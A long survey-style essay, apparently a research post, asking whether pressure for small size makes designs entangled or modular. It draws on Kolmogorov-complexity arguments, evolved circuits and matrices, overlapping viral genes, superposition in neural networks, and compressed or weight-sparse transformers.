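K(D) ≈ K(S₁) + K(D | S₁) ≈ K(S₂) + K(D | S₂)

Making either library first adds almost no length, so by the formula for intermediate results, a very short program can recover either library from the data. Two such programs together can recover both, so K(S₁, S₂, D) ≈ K(D). Applying the chain rule once more gives

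K(D) ≈ K(S₁, S₂) + K(D | S₁, S₂)

Some nearly shortest program therefore generates both libraries first and then uses them to generate the data. If the libraries are independent, K(S₁, S₂) splits into K(S₁) + K(S₂), and the new program can reuse, unchanged, the two original programs that generate the libraries.

Suppose K(D) is 10,000 bits, the physics library takes 3,000 and the agent library takes 2,000. The program that starts with the physics library needs 7,000 more bits to make the data, and the one that starts with the agent library needs 8,000. The combined program has both libraries available, so its last stage needs only 5,000. One commenter suspected that the combined program could make both libraries and throw one away. Wentworth replied that this cannot work when the libraries are independent and of substantial size, because the last stage would be too short to make the data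 from one library alone.

Another commenter raised the more serious objection that a program can make the data from S₁ in the ordinary way and then find S₂ by searching through possible programs. Such a program is close to the shortest that produces all three strings, yet it doesn't use S₂ to make the data. The commenter suggested that for some data, all the nearly shortest programs might work this way.

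The combined program also doesn't have to use the second library as a library. In the example, the last stage could try all 2^7000 possible ways of continuing from S₁ and keep only those from whose output the short recovery program produces S₂. About one in 2^2000 candidates passes this check, so 5,000 bits are enough to pick out the right one. The agent library would save the 2,000 bits that the theorem promises, but the program would use it only to check guesses. Because K ignores running time, even a search that could never finish in practice adds only the few bits needed to describe it.

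The result also assumes programs that already have meaningful intermediate strings. It shows that one short program can have several such strings, but not that a shortest program must have any.

Wentworth himself calls the result "kind of toy" because its parts have to be self-contained. The best compressions of real data would probably begin by defining new languages or libraries that all the later parts use, and a part taken from such a program would not run without those definitions. Wentworth hopes other methods can handle this sharing and that researchers could then combine them to deal with more complicated programs.

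## Does pressure for small size produce entangled designs in evolution?

Nobody can find the shortest program for a complicated behaviour, but a computer can evolve small designs that people can inspect. It starts with random designs, scores them on a task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) write in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that the resulting networks, circuits and programs almost never split into subsystems, because non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score better. Only the claim about scores could show that the smallest design is entangled. If non-modular designs are merely more numerous, the search will tend to end at one even when a modular design is just as small.

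### Ten gates or eleven

Two of the same researchers had run the best-known experiment four years earlier. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and engineers can build every other gate from it. The circuits had to compute

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

With this goal fixed, the evolved circuits mostly used 10 gates and had a modularity score of 0.12. The score measures how concentrated connections are within groups of gates rather than between them. It is around 0 for a circuit with no modular structure, with a maximum of 1.

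Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, replacing the AND in the middle with an OR and later changing it back. They called these modularly varying goals because the different goals share subproblems, here the two XORs. The circuits now used 11 gates and scored 0.54. They had one module for each XOR and a third that computed AND or OR, and rewiring a few connections was enough to adapt them after each change of goal. But the modules lasted only while the goal kept changing. When Kashtan and Alon started with modular circuits, fixed the goal and applied slight pressure for small size, the modules disappeared within tens of generations.

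The eleventh gate looks like the price of modularity, but a count of the gates shows otherwise. Here are the three functions written with NAND alone:

```
def xor(a, b):
    m = nand(a, b)
    return nand(nand(a, m), nand(b, m))

def and_(a, b):
    m = nand(a, b)
    return nand(m, m)

def or_(a, b):
    return nand(nand(a, a), nand(b, b))
```

XOR takes four NAND gates, AND takes two and OR takes three. A modular circuit with two XORs and an AND therefore needs 10 gates, the same number the entangled circuits used. It needs an eleventh only when it also has to compute OR. The extra gate lets the circuit switch goals quickly, because a last module with three gates can compute AND as `nand(nand(a, b), nand(b, a))`, which differs from the OR above in only two connections.

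Evolution under a fixed goal produced tangled circuits even though a modular circuit of the same size existed, probably because there are many more tangled circuits than modular ones. Every NAND gate has two inputs, so a circuit with 10 gates has 20 connections into gates however they are arranged. A mutation that moves a connection from one module to another therefore doesn't make the circuit larger. The number of designs matters in a search that wanders among many equally good circuits, but we can learn little from it about the shortest programs, since each output has only a few of them. The experiment shows that modules can decay under a fixed goal, but not that entangled circuits are smaller.

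Changing the goal also made evolution faster. In later simulations, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution took to reach the same goal when it was fixed, so a goal that took 100 times as long had about 25 times the speed-up. Goals that changed at random, without shared subproblems, usually produced neither modules nor faster evolution.

Some natural examples fit this pattern. Kashtan and colleagues cite evidence that bacteria in constant environments, such as parasites that live inside cells, have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria in changing environments such as soil. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post based on a chapter of Alon's textbook, adds the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins. Its job hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. However, these are correlations, and it is unclear how often natural environments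 change one subproblem at a time. Varied goals might similarly keep a planner separate inside a policy, but an 11-gate circuit is weak evidence for that.

### Two weak links or one strong link

The 2009 paper replaces the circuits with a model simple enough to solve by hand. A design is now a square table of numbers, or matrix, that turns inputs into outputs. With two of each,

output₁ = a₁₁ × input₁ + a₁₂ × input₂

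output₂ = a₂₁ × input₁ + a₂₂ × input₂

The design is modular if a₁₂ and a₂₁ are zero, so that each output depends only on its own input. A design loses fitness for inaccurate outputs, and it also loses ε times the sum of the squares of the four numbers. Since ε is small, accuracy matters more than this second penalty, which decides among designs that work.

Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). Any matrix works if each of its rows adds up to 1. One option is the identity matrix, which passes each input straight to its own output. Another has ½ in all four places, so that each output is the average of both inputs. Their order depends on how one measures size:

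| Measure of size | All four entries ½ | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| Number of non-zero entries | 4 | 2 |

The model penalizes the sum of squared connection strengths, so the entangled matrix receives half the penalty of the modular one, even though it has twice as many connections. Squaring favors several weak links over one strong link. One link of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two links of strength ½ add ¼ each, or ½ together. If the penalty were instead a fixed amount per connection, the modular matrix would have the smaller penalty. Whether pressure for small size favors entangled designs therefore depends on how size is measured.

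Even penalizing the number of connections doesn't quite select for modularity. A matrix in which both outputs copy the first input also meets the goal with two non-zero entries, but its outputs are not separate.

Kashtan and colleagues report that other costs, including the sum of absolute values and costs that level off for strong connections, lead to conclusions similar to those for squares. The tie in the table doesn't show why, but their example with three inputs does. Its goal is to turn (1, −1, −1.4) into (1, −2.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 1.2, −1.9) into (0.5, −0.7, 3.1). The following modular matrix does this by passing on the first input and treating the other two as a separate pair:

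```
1  0  0
0  1  1
0  1 -1
```

The squares of the modular matrix's entries add up to 5, while those of the best non-modular matrix add up to only 3.7. For this goal, a non-modular matrix can also have a smaller sum of absolute values. The modular matrix's sum is 5, and replacing its top row with approximately (0, −0.34, −0.47) lowers this to 4.81 while keeping the outputs correct. The new matrix computes its first output from the second and third inputs, without using the first. This works because the goal tests only two sets of inputs, and in both of them the first input can be calculated from the other two with the same formula.

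The modular matrix has five non-zero entries, and no matrix that meets the goal has fewer. Eight others also have five, because the second and third rows can each use any two of the three inputs. Only the modular matrix has entries that are all 0, 1 or −1, while each of the others includes less simple values such as −2.98 or 2.11. A measure that counts the digits needed to write out the entries, as description length does, would probably be lowest for the modular matrix, partly because the example was built from simple numbers.

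Weight decay also penalises the sum of squares, so this example supports Ivan Vendrov's point that it need not favour short descriptions.

If the two-input model's goal alternates with a new one, which turns (1, −1) into (1, −1), only the identity matrix meets both goals. For the top row, the original goal requires a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and the new one requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, so a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0. By the same reasoning, the bottom row must be (0, 1). The identity matrix's sum of squares is still twice that of the all-halves matrix, but the all-halves matrix now fails half the time.

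When evolution alternates between goals, the modules come from structure that the goals share, and several goals together reveal that structure more fully than one does. Alternation alone doesn't create modules. Kashtan and colleagues point out that if the only matrix that meets both goals is tangled, evolution quickly converges on it. If no matrix meets both, the design settles near a compromise that serves neither well.

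The model also explains the speed-up. Under a fixed goal, a design moves quickly to a matrix that works, then drifts slowly along the line of working matrices towards the one with the lowest penalty. These movements have rates 2(2 + ε) and 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the drift is about 200 times slower. With alternating goals, each change sends the design quickly towards the other goal's line, and it soon reaches the point where the lines cross. If the goals stop changing, it drifts back towards the all-halves matrix at the slow rate.

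The model makes an important simplification in that a single matrix can meet both goals at once, whereas a circuit has to be rewired to turn AND into OR. In a variant where the two goals need slightly different modules, the matrix stays modular and its entries change after each switch of goal.

### Charging for connections

Every connection in a brain uses material, space and energy, however weak it is. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether such connection costs are enough to produce modules when the goal never changes. They evolved neural networks to detect whether the left four and right four of eight pixels each contained one of a set of patterns. Some populations evolved for performance alone. In others, selection also favoured low connection costs, but only a quarter of the time. Each version ran 50 times, with 1,000 networks evolving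 for 25,000 generations.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs where left and right inputs fell into separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" (median) | 65 | 3 |

The scores are on a different scale from Kashtan and Alon's, so 0.42 here can't be compared directly with their 0.54. For the last row, Clune and colleagues compared only networks that already performed perfectly on the original task.

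The main version of the cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. Unlike a sum of squared strengths, it counts a weak connection as much as a strong one of the same length, so splitting a connection into two weaker ones does not reduce it. Counting the connections gave similar results, as the matrix example would suggest.

Clune and colleagues tested whether the networks might have fewer connections just because mutations removed them. They made removals ten times as likely as additions, but the networks became neither sparser nor modular. Selecting for a random number instead of the connection cost had no such effect either. They then searched for the best networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks that performed perfectly turned up across the whole range, but those with the lowest connection cost were modular. On this task, pressure for small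 size favoured modules when size was measured by connections.

Penalizing connections also raised the modularity score, though by less, on a task with no separate halves, which asked whether any four pixels were on. Some of the score therefore reflects sparse wiring rather than a division of labour. There were also about 10^90 possible networks, so the search may have missed tangled ones with a lower penalty. Clune and colleagues accept the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one, but they claim that evolution reaches good modular designs more readily. This matters for what evolution produces, whereas the question of the shortest possible program concerns the best designs, even if they are hard to reach.

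Changing goals also raised modularity in these simulations, and adding a connection cost raised it further. But the effect of changing goals may be fragile. A team that tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment in 2022 tentatively reported that the result did not replicate.

In other simulations, the result can easily go the other way when connections are not penalized. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, selected networks for how quickly they learned. Each network received an image on a 5×5 grid and had to identify which of nine patterns it contained and in which of nine positions. A layer of hidden units connected the inputs to the outputs, and each unit could serve one task or both.

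The winning design depended on the formula used to measure errors in training. With an older formula, the sum of squared errors, evolution separated the hidden units into one set for each task. With cross entropy, every hidden unit served both tasks, and the networks learned faster than the modular ones had. When a unit serves two tasks, training on one can disturb the other. The sum of squared errors makes badly wrong outputs slow to correct, so avoiding this disturbance is an advantage. Cross entropy makes those outputs easier to correct, and the network can then benefit from having more connections. The shared design won with as few as 9 hidden units, the minimum for the task, and with as many as 1,000.

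Bullinaria then limited the share of possible connections between the hidden units and the outputs. As the limit fell, the number of shared hidden units fell almost in a straight line, reaching roughly zero when only half the connections were allowed. This is because each task had nine outputs, so a hidden unit that serves only one task uses half of its possible connections. A network could also have met the limit by dropping connections at random and keeping its units shared, but such networks learned more slowly. Some other pairs of tasks favoured separate units even without a limit, and Bullinaria found no general rule for predicting which pairs would.

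A stronger bias towards sparse connections can also make some control tasks much harder to solve, according to earlier work that Bernatskiy and Bongard describe in *Evolving morphology automatically reformulates the problem of designing modular control* (2018). They had also studied a simulated robot whose body and task ruled out modular controllers. Evolution was much faster with a different body that made modular control possible for the same task. They caution that modular networks in general may adapt faster because they tend to have fewer connections to adjust, and not because their modules can improve separately.

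### Two genes in the same letters

A genome is more like a program than these networks are, because it is a string of letters and its length is the number of letters. The virus φX174, which infects the bacterium *E. coli*, has a genome of 5,386 letters that encodes 11 proteins, and some of its genes share letters.

This is possible because a cell reads a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or tells the cell to stop. The same letters give different codons if reading starts one letter later. Gene E, whose protein bursts the host cell, lies entirely inside gene D, whose protein helps to assemble new viruses. This is the stretch where gene E begins:

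```
Gene D:  TAT GGT ACG CTG G..
Gene E:   ATG GTA CGC TGG
```

Gene D's codons specify tyrosine, glycine, threonine and leucine. Gene E's specify methionine, which also marks the start of a protein, then valine, arginine and tryptophan. A change to one letter can alter both proteins, so the genes are entangled in the strict sense. But the two proteins do different jobs, so the genes share only letters, unlike the merged list routines in a compiler, which reuse a common function.

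Overlapping genes save space because the genetic code has spare room, even though, by the chain rule, merging two unrelated strings can save at most a fixed number of bits. There are 64 codons but only 21 meanings, counting "stop", so a codon can hold 6 bits while its meaning needs at most about 4.4. A two-bit field that holds one of three answers wastes space in the same way. Proteins can also often tolerate a change of amino acid, which leaves more freedom. The virus relies on its host to read its genes, so it cannot switch to a tighter code, but it can fit another gene into the spare room. A computer program can instead begin with a short routine that unpacks the rest from a tighter format.

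Jaschke, Lieberman and colleagues (2012), in *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast*, gave each gene its own stretch of DNA, duplicating shared letters where necessary. Overlaps make up 16.8 per cent of the natural genome, and in two places three genes share the same letters. The researchers also changed 22 letters to disable old signals left inside other genes. In the stretch above, one change turned TAT into TAC. Both specify tyrosine, so gene D's protein stayed the same, but gene E's start signal became ACG and stopped working there. The full design had 6,302 letters, 17 per cent more than the original.

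The virus's shell, however, works well only with a genome within a few per cent of the natural length. So Jaschke and colleagues removed 916 letters from gene F, which encodes the shell's main protein, and put a complete copy of that gene in the host bacteria. This brought the genome back to 5,386 letters, and it produced live viruses. When the host made plenty of the missing protein, the virus cleared spots in a layer of bacteria that averaged 4.1 millimetres across, compared with 4.4 for the natural virus on the same host. When the host made very little of it, the spots were only 0.6 millimetres across.

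So none of the overlaps is essential for making working proteins. This fits the idea that the overlaps evolved to pack more genes into a small shell. However, the experiment moved the extra length into the host and did not test a virus carrying all 6,302 letters.

*Genome Modularization Reveals Overlapped Gene Topology Is Necessary for Efficient Viral Reproduction* (Wright, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) later found that separating the genes had drawbacks besides added length: the decompressed virus replicated less well, was less stable and attached less readily to its hosts. About 30 per cent of its proteins also appeared in abnormal patterns during infection. Overlaps may therefore help to coordinate the genes, or the rest of the genome may have adapted to them. Saving space is probably not the only reason for overlaps in general, since about 30 per cent of genes in bacteria and similar single-celled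 organisms overlap a neighbour, and those genomes don't have to fit inside a virus shell.

Chan, Kosuri and Endy had already redesigned part of a larger virus, T7. In *Refactoring bacteriophage T7* (2005), they replaced its first 11,515 pairs of letters with 12,179 new ones, an increase of about 6 per cent. They aimed to give every element a clear boundary and a single function, with no overlaps. The virus survived, but Jaschke and colleagues, whose team included Endy, describe its fitness as significantly reduced. Separating its early genes halved the size of the spots it cleared. Other researchers later let the redesigned virus evolve until it had nearly regained its natural fitness. By then, about 35 per cent of the design changes had disappeared.

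## Why do neural networks store several features in the same units?

Each layer of a neural network has a fixed number of units, so its space is limited, like that of the virus φX174, whose shell has little room for a longer genome. A unit, or neuron, holds one number, so a layer with 1,000 units passes on 1,000 numbers for each input. Researchers often find "polysemantic" units in trained networks, which respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

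The idea is older, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it directly in networks small enough to understand in detail.

### Five features in two dimensions

One of these networks squeezes five features into a layer with two units and then tries to recover all five. It multiplies the list of feature values, x, by a table of weights, W, to get two numbers, h. It then uses the same weights in reverse:

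h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of five constants called biases. We can draw each feature's two weights in W as an arrow in a plane. When the features are on all the time, the trained network stores only the two most important ones, with their arrows at right angles. When each feature is off 80 per cent of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, and their arrows form a pentagon.

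Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72° apart, and non-neighbouring arrows are 144° apart. Suppose only feature 1 is on. Its arrow points partly in the same direction as those of its neighbours, features 2 and 5, so they pick up cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of its signal. This unwanted signal is called interference. Features 3 and 4 pick up −0.81 of the signal, which ReLU turns into 0.

A negative bias can cancel the positive interference, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the bias removes. If every arrow has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447, feature 1 comes out as 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours come out as 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two are also 0. Two units can therefore carry five on-off features perfectly if at most one is on at a time.

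Errors appear when two features are on together. If features 1 and 2 are on, both come out as about 1.45 instead of 1. If features 1 and 3 are on, both come out as 0, while feature 2, which is off, comes out as 0.45.

### Why rare features are worth sharing

Whether these errors matter depends on how often features switch on together. Suppose all five features are equally important, are always 0 or 1, and switch on independently. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over the five features. A feature without an arrow always comes out as its average value.

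| How often each feature is on | Two features at right angles | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Storing only two features is best when features are on half the time. Opposite pairs are best when features are on 20 per cent of the time, and the pentagon is best at 10 per cent. Elhage and colleagues found these two designs at the same levels, although their features varied in importance and could take any value from 0 to 1.

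Ignoring a feature causes an error mainly when that feature is on, while sharing units between features causes an error only when two of them are on together. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, the error from ignoring features falls to about a tenth and the error from sharing falls to about a hundredth. Sharing therefore always causes less error than ignoring when features are rare enough.

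This result depends on ReLU. Without it, negative interference does as much harm as positive interference, and the network never gains by storing more features than it has units. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two rare features stored in a single unit. With ReLU, a network can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

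A layer can also use superposition and still leave out some features, as with the opposite pairs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation, and calls it full representation when every feature has a direction, as in the pentagon.

Superposition saves units, but it doesn't let a layer hold more information. Shi and colleagues point out that rearranging the arrows doesn't increase the number of states a layer can distinguish at a given precision. A layer can use fewer units because features that are rarely on produce few patterns. With at most one of five features on, there are only six patterns, which need about 2.6 bits. If exactly five of 1,000 features are on, specifying which five takes about 43 bits. Giving each feature its own unit leaves most of the layer's capacity unused.

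### Overlap in language models

A pentagon in a plane is a crowded arrangement, but there is far more room in the layers of a large language model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a formula for the least overlap that n arrows of length 1 can have in m dimensions. Some pair must overlap by at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

With 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the overlap between features is about 0.015, compared with 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. When there are many more features than dimensions, the squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling a layer's width roughly halves the error from interference.

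Liu and colleagues found this pattern in a version of the toy model where some features were more common than others. When the network stored all its features with overlaps, its loss (the measure of error in training) fell in proportion to 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies. When it stored only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss.

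Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on width m, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. This supports the idea that superposition helps large models. But they treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature, and looked for overlap only in the weights that produce the final output. Shi and colleagues note that this leaves the intermediate layers unmeasured.

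A penalty on squared weights can favour or reduce entanglement, even in very simple networks. In the toy model, stronger weight decay reduced superposition, but in the matrices that Kashtan and colleagues studied, a penalty on squared weights favoured the entangled design. The results differ because those matrices had to do the whole task, whereas the toy network can reduce its weights by dropping rare features.

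### Storing features and computing with them

So far, the network has only had to recover the features it stored. A useful network also has to compute new ones, such as "in French and about music", which is harder in shared units.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of features. The obvious design has one neuron per pair, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if a and b are both on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

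Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random selection of features, and the neuron fires only when at least two of them are on. To check whether two features a and b are both on, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If both features are on, all of these neurons fire. If a is on with some third feature c but b is off, only the few neurons also connected to c fire, and the average stays close to 0.

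When every input feature has its own unit, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. When the inputs are also in superposition, the number is about m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract and about √m according to one of its theorems, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers to keep interference from building up over many layers. A deep network of width d can then simulate a circuit of width about d^1.5, as long as few of the circuit's values are 1 at any moment.

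Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds. Consider a network of fixed design whose parameters determine which m′ features it computes, for example which pairs of inputs it combines with AND. For a broad class of such tasks:

- its parameters need at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits;
- it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, and a design of theirs comes close to this with about √m′ log m′.

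Storing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ neurons, so computing needs exponentially more neurons than storing. This lower bound on computing doesn't conflict with the network that computes every AND, because that network combines all pairs and nobody has to specify which ones.

The bound on bits matters most for program length. One task Adler and Shavit consider is rearranging features into a given order. A set of 1,000 features has 1,000! possible orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits to specify one. A 33 × 33 table of eight-bit weights could hold that many, so the bound would allow a layer of 33 neurons instead of 1,000. But a plain list of the 1,000 destinations takes only 10 bits per feature, or 10,000 in total. Superposition might therefore reduce the number of neurons by a factor of 30, but it could shorten the description by at most 15 per cent.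 The proof applies to any program that reads parameters, however entangled, and a similar result holds even if the program may make some errors.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the theory from logic gates to small neural networks that share one larger network. How many small networks fit depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons. Here too, superposition uses fewer neurons, but the larger network still holds the information that distinguishes one small network from another.

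### Can 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

These constructions show what is possible, but not what training produces. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features and add the result to the original value. A network that devotes each neuron to one feature and ignores the other 50 has a loss of about 0.083 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and seemed to treat all 100 features alike, so it appeared to compute in superposition.

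Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended detail of the set-up. The network received its inputs through fixed random directions that were not quite at right angles, which mixed a little of every feature into its target outputs. The network had no advantage without this mixing, and its advantage at first grew almost in proportion to the amount of mixing. When a network trained with mixing was then trained on the task without it, its loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple 50-feature solution. The network had been relying on the mixing rather than computing twice as many functions as it had neurons.

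In July 2026, one of the same researchers reported a version that does seem to work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and scored the network by the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. One error of 1 then counts as much as sixteen errors of ½, rather than four. This penalizes ignoring a feature completely much more than computing every feature imprecisely.

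When trained on squared errors, the network learned 50 features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth powers of the errors, it computed all 100 about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Its loss was roughly 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half the features. As in Bullinaria's simulations, changing the error formula alone changed whether the network separated its tasks.

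The set of neurons that a feature uses acts as its codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. In every case, the network's strongest output was the second feature. They could also rebuild the network from the list of codewords and three numbers, with a loss 13 per cent higher. A list of codewords they designed themselves worked just as well. A network can thus be entangled at the level of neurons and still have a simple description in terms of features.

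*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites another study by the same two researchers, who disturbed the activity of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. The deep networks that Hänni and colleagues constructed need this kind of error correction.

However, the 50-neuron experiment limited only the number of neurons, and the network could use all 10,000 of its weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained networks to compute every AND, also allowed many parameters. Both experiments therefore test the effect of scarce neurons rather than the effect of a limit on description length.

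### Compressing a program with known parts

In most trained networks, it is hard to tell which parts of the computation have merged, because nobody knows what the original parts were. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Tracr* by starting with a readable program. Their compiler translates programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They then compressed the resulting network into fewer dimensions and compared the compressed version with the original.

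Their main example calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do, it looks like this:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each letter as "x" or not. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over that selection. For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

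A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Tracr follows a strict form of modularity, giving every variable its own dimensions in the stream and reserving them throughout the network. The compiled program needs 14 dimensions, 12 for the inputs and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

To compress the network, Lindner and colleagues added one table of weights that converts the 14 dimensions into fewer whenever a layer writes to the stream, and back to 14 whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this table. The training rewarded correct answers and layer outputs that matched those of the original network.

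The network worked essentially as well with six dimensions as with 14, but got worse with fewer than six. Lindner and colleagues examined the version with eight dimensions in detail:

| Variable | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The input letter "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` | Mostly kept separate dimensions |
| The input letters "a", "b" and "c" | Dropped, since the program doesn't need to tell them apart |
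| The position of each letter | Stored in overlapping directions |
| The input letter "x" and `is_x` | Shared part of their space |

Part of the saving came from deleting information that the program never used, which is not entanglement. The position features overlapped because a letter has only one position at a time, so they never occur together. The input letter "x" and `is_x` overlapped because they hold nearly the same information, although `is_x` appears only in a later layer. This matches the chain rule, by which merging saves only shared information.

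A second program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers, changed more under compression. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The original used a separate dimension for every possible place, so third place out of five was 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The compressed network seems to have stored the place as one number in a single dimension. It apparently still worked out each item's place and moved the item there, but it encoded the place differently. Some of the smaller circuits described earlier also came from changing how the wires encoded data.

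The experiment shows that limiting a network's width can merge variables and change how the network encodes them, even when training also rewards similarity to the original. It does not show whether the same pressure would merge the steps of a computation, because the weights that carry out each step were frozen. The smaller network also isn't necessarily a shorter program. The RASP source is three lines long, while the table that compresses 14 dimensions into six contains 84 trained numbers.

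Lindner and colleagues mention later work with other aims. Conmy and colleagues used compiled transformers to test a method for finding circuits automatically, and Friedman and colleagues trained transformers to learn readable programs instead of compiling human-written ones.

### What does separation cost?

Another approach is to prevent the network from mixing features during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily contribute to many unrelated computations.

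Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could do it. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. When Gao and colleagues removed such circuits and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

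The separation is incomplete. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but a circuit that tracks nested brackets has 283 connections from six channels. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that wider models might remove it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

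Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Separating functions need not lengthen the description that much, because much of the computing is multiplication by zero, and a description can leave the zeros out. It does have to specify where the non-zero weights are, which takes about 11 bits for each if one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. These addresses are an interface cost, like the names of modules in a library. A dense network doesn't need them because every position is filled.

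Suppose a sparse model needs 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one because it has 1,000 times as many weights, of which one in 1,000 is non-zero. The two models then have the same number of non-zero weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, recording the positions of the non-zero weights makes the sparse model's description about 70 per cent longer than the dense model's. If the sparse model instead needs only 100 times the computing because it has 100 times as many weights, with the same fraction non-zero, it has a tenth as many non-zero weights as the dense model and a much shorter description. These hypothetical cases show that the computing figures are compatible with the sparse model having either a longer or a shorter description.

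Kong and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, came closer to a direct test by splitting each neuron into several with fewer connections, while keeping the total number of non-zero weights the same. On logical tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, especially when each neuron had previously handled many features. So separating features can improve performance when connections are limited but neurons are plentiful. This agrees with the evolution experiments of Clune and colleagues, in which penalizing connections favoured modules.

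Elhage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering computing time. A dense network has to evaluate every neuron on every input. If a network could skip inactive neurons without extra computation, giving each feature its own neuron would take no more computation than sharing one, and would avoid interference. They therefore predict less superposition in networks that activate only some of their parts for each input.

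### Features that share units but can still come apart

Features that share units can still be separable. In the pentagon, each unit serves several features, but each feature has its own column of two weights in W. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a method that splits a network's weights into simple components, and tests it on this kind of toy model. The correct decomposition has one component per feature, consisting of that feature's column with zeros everywhere else. When a feature is off, removing its column has little effect on the output.

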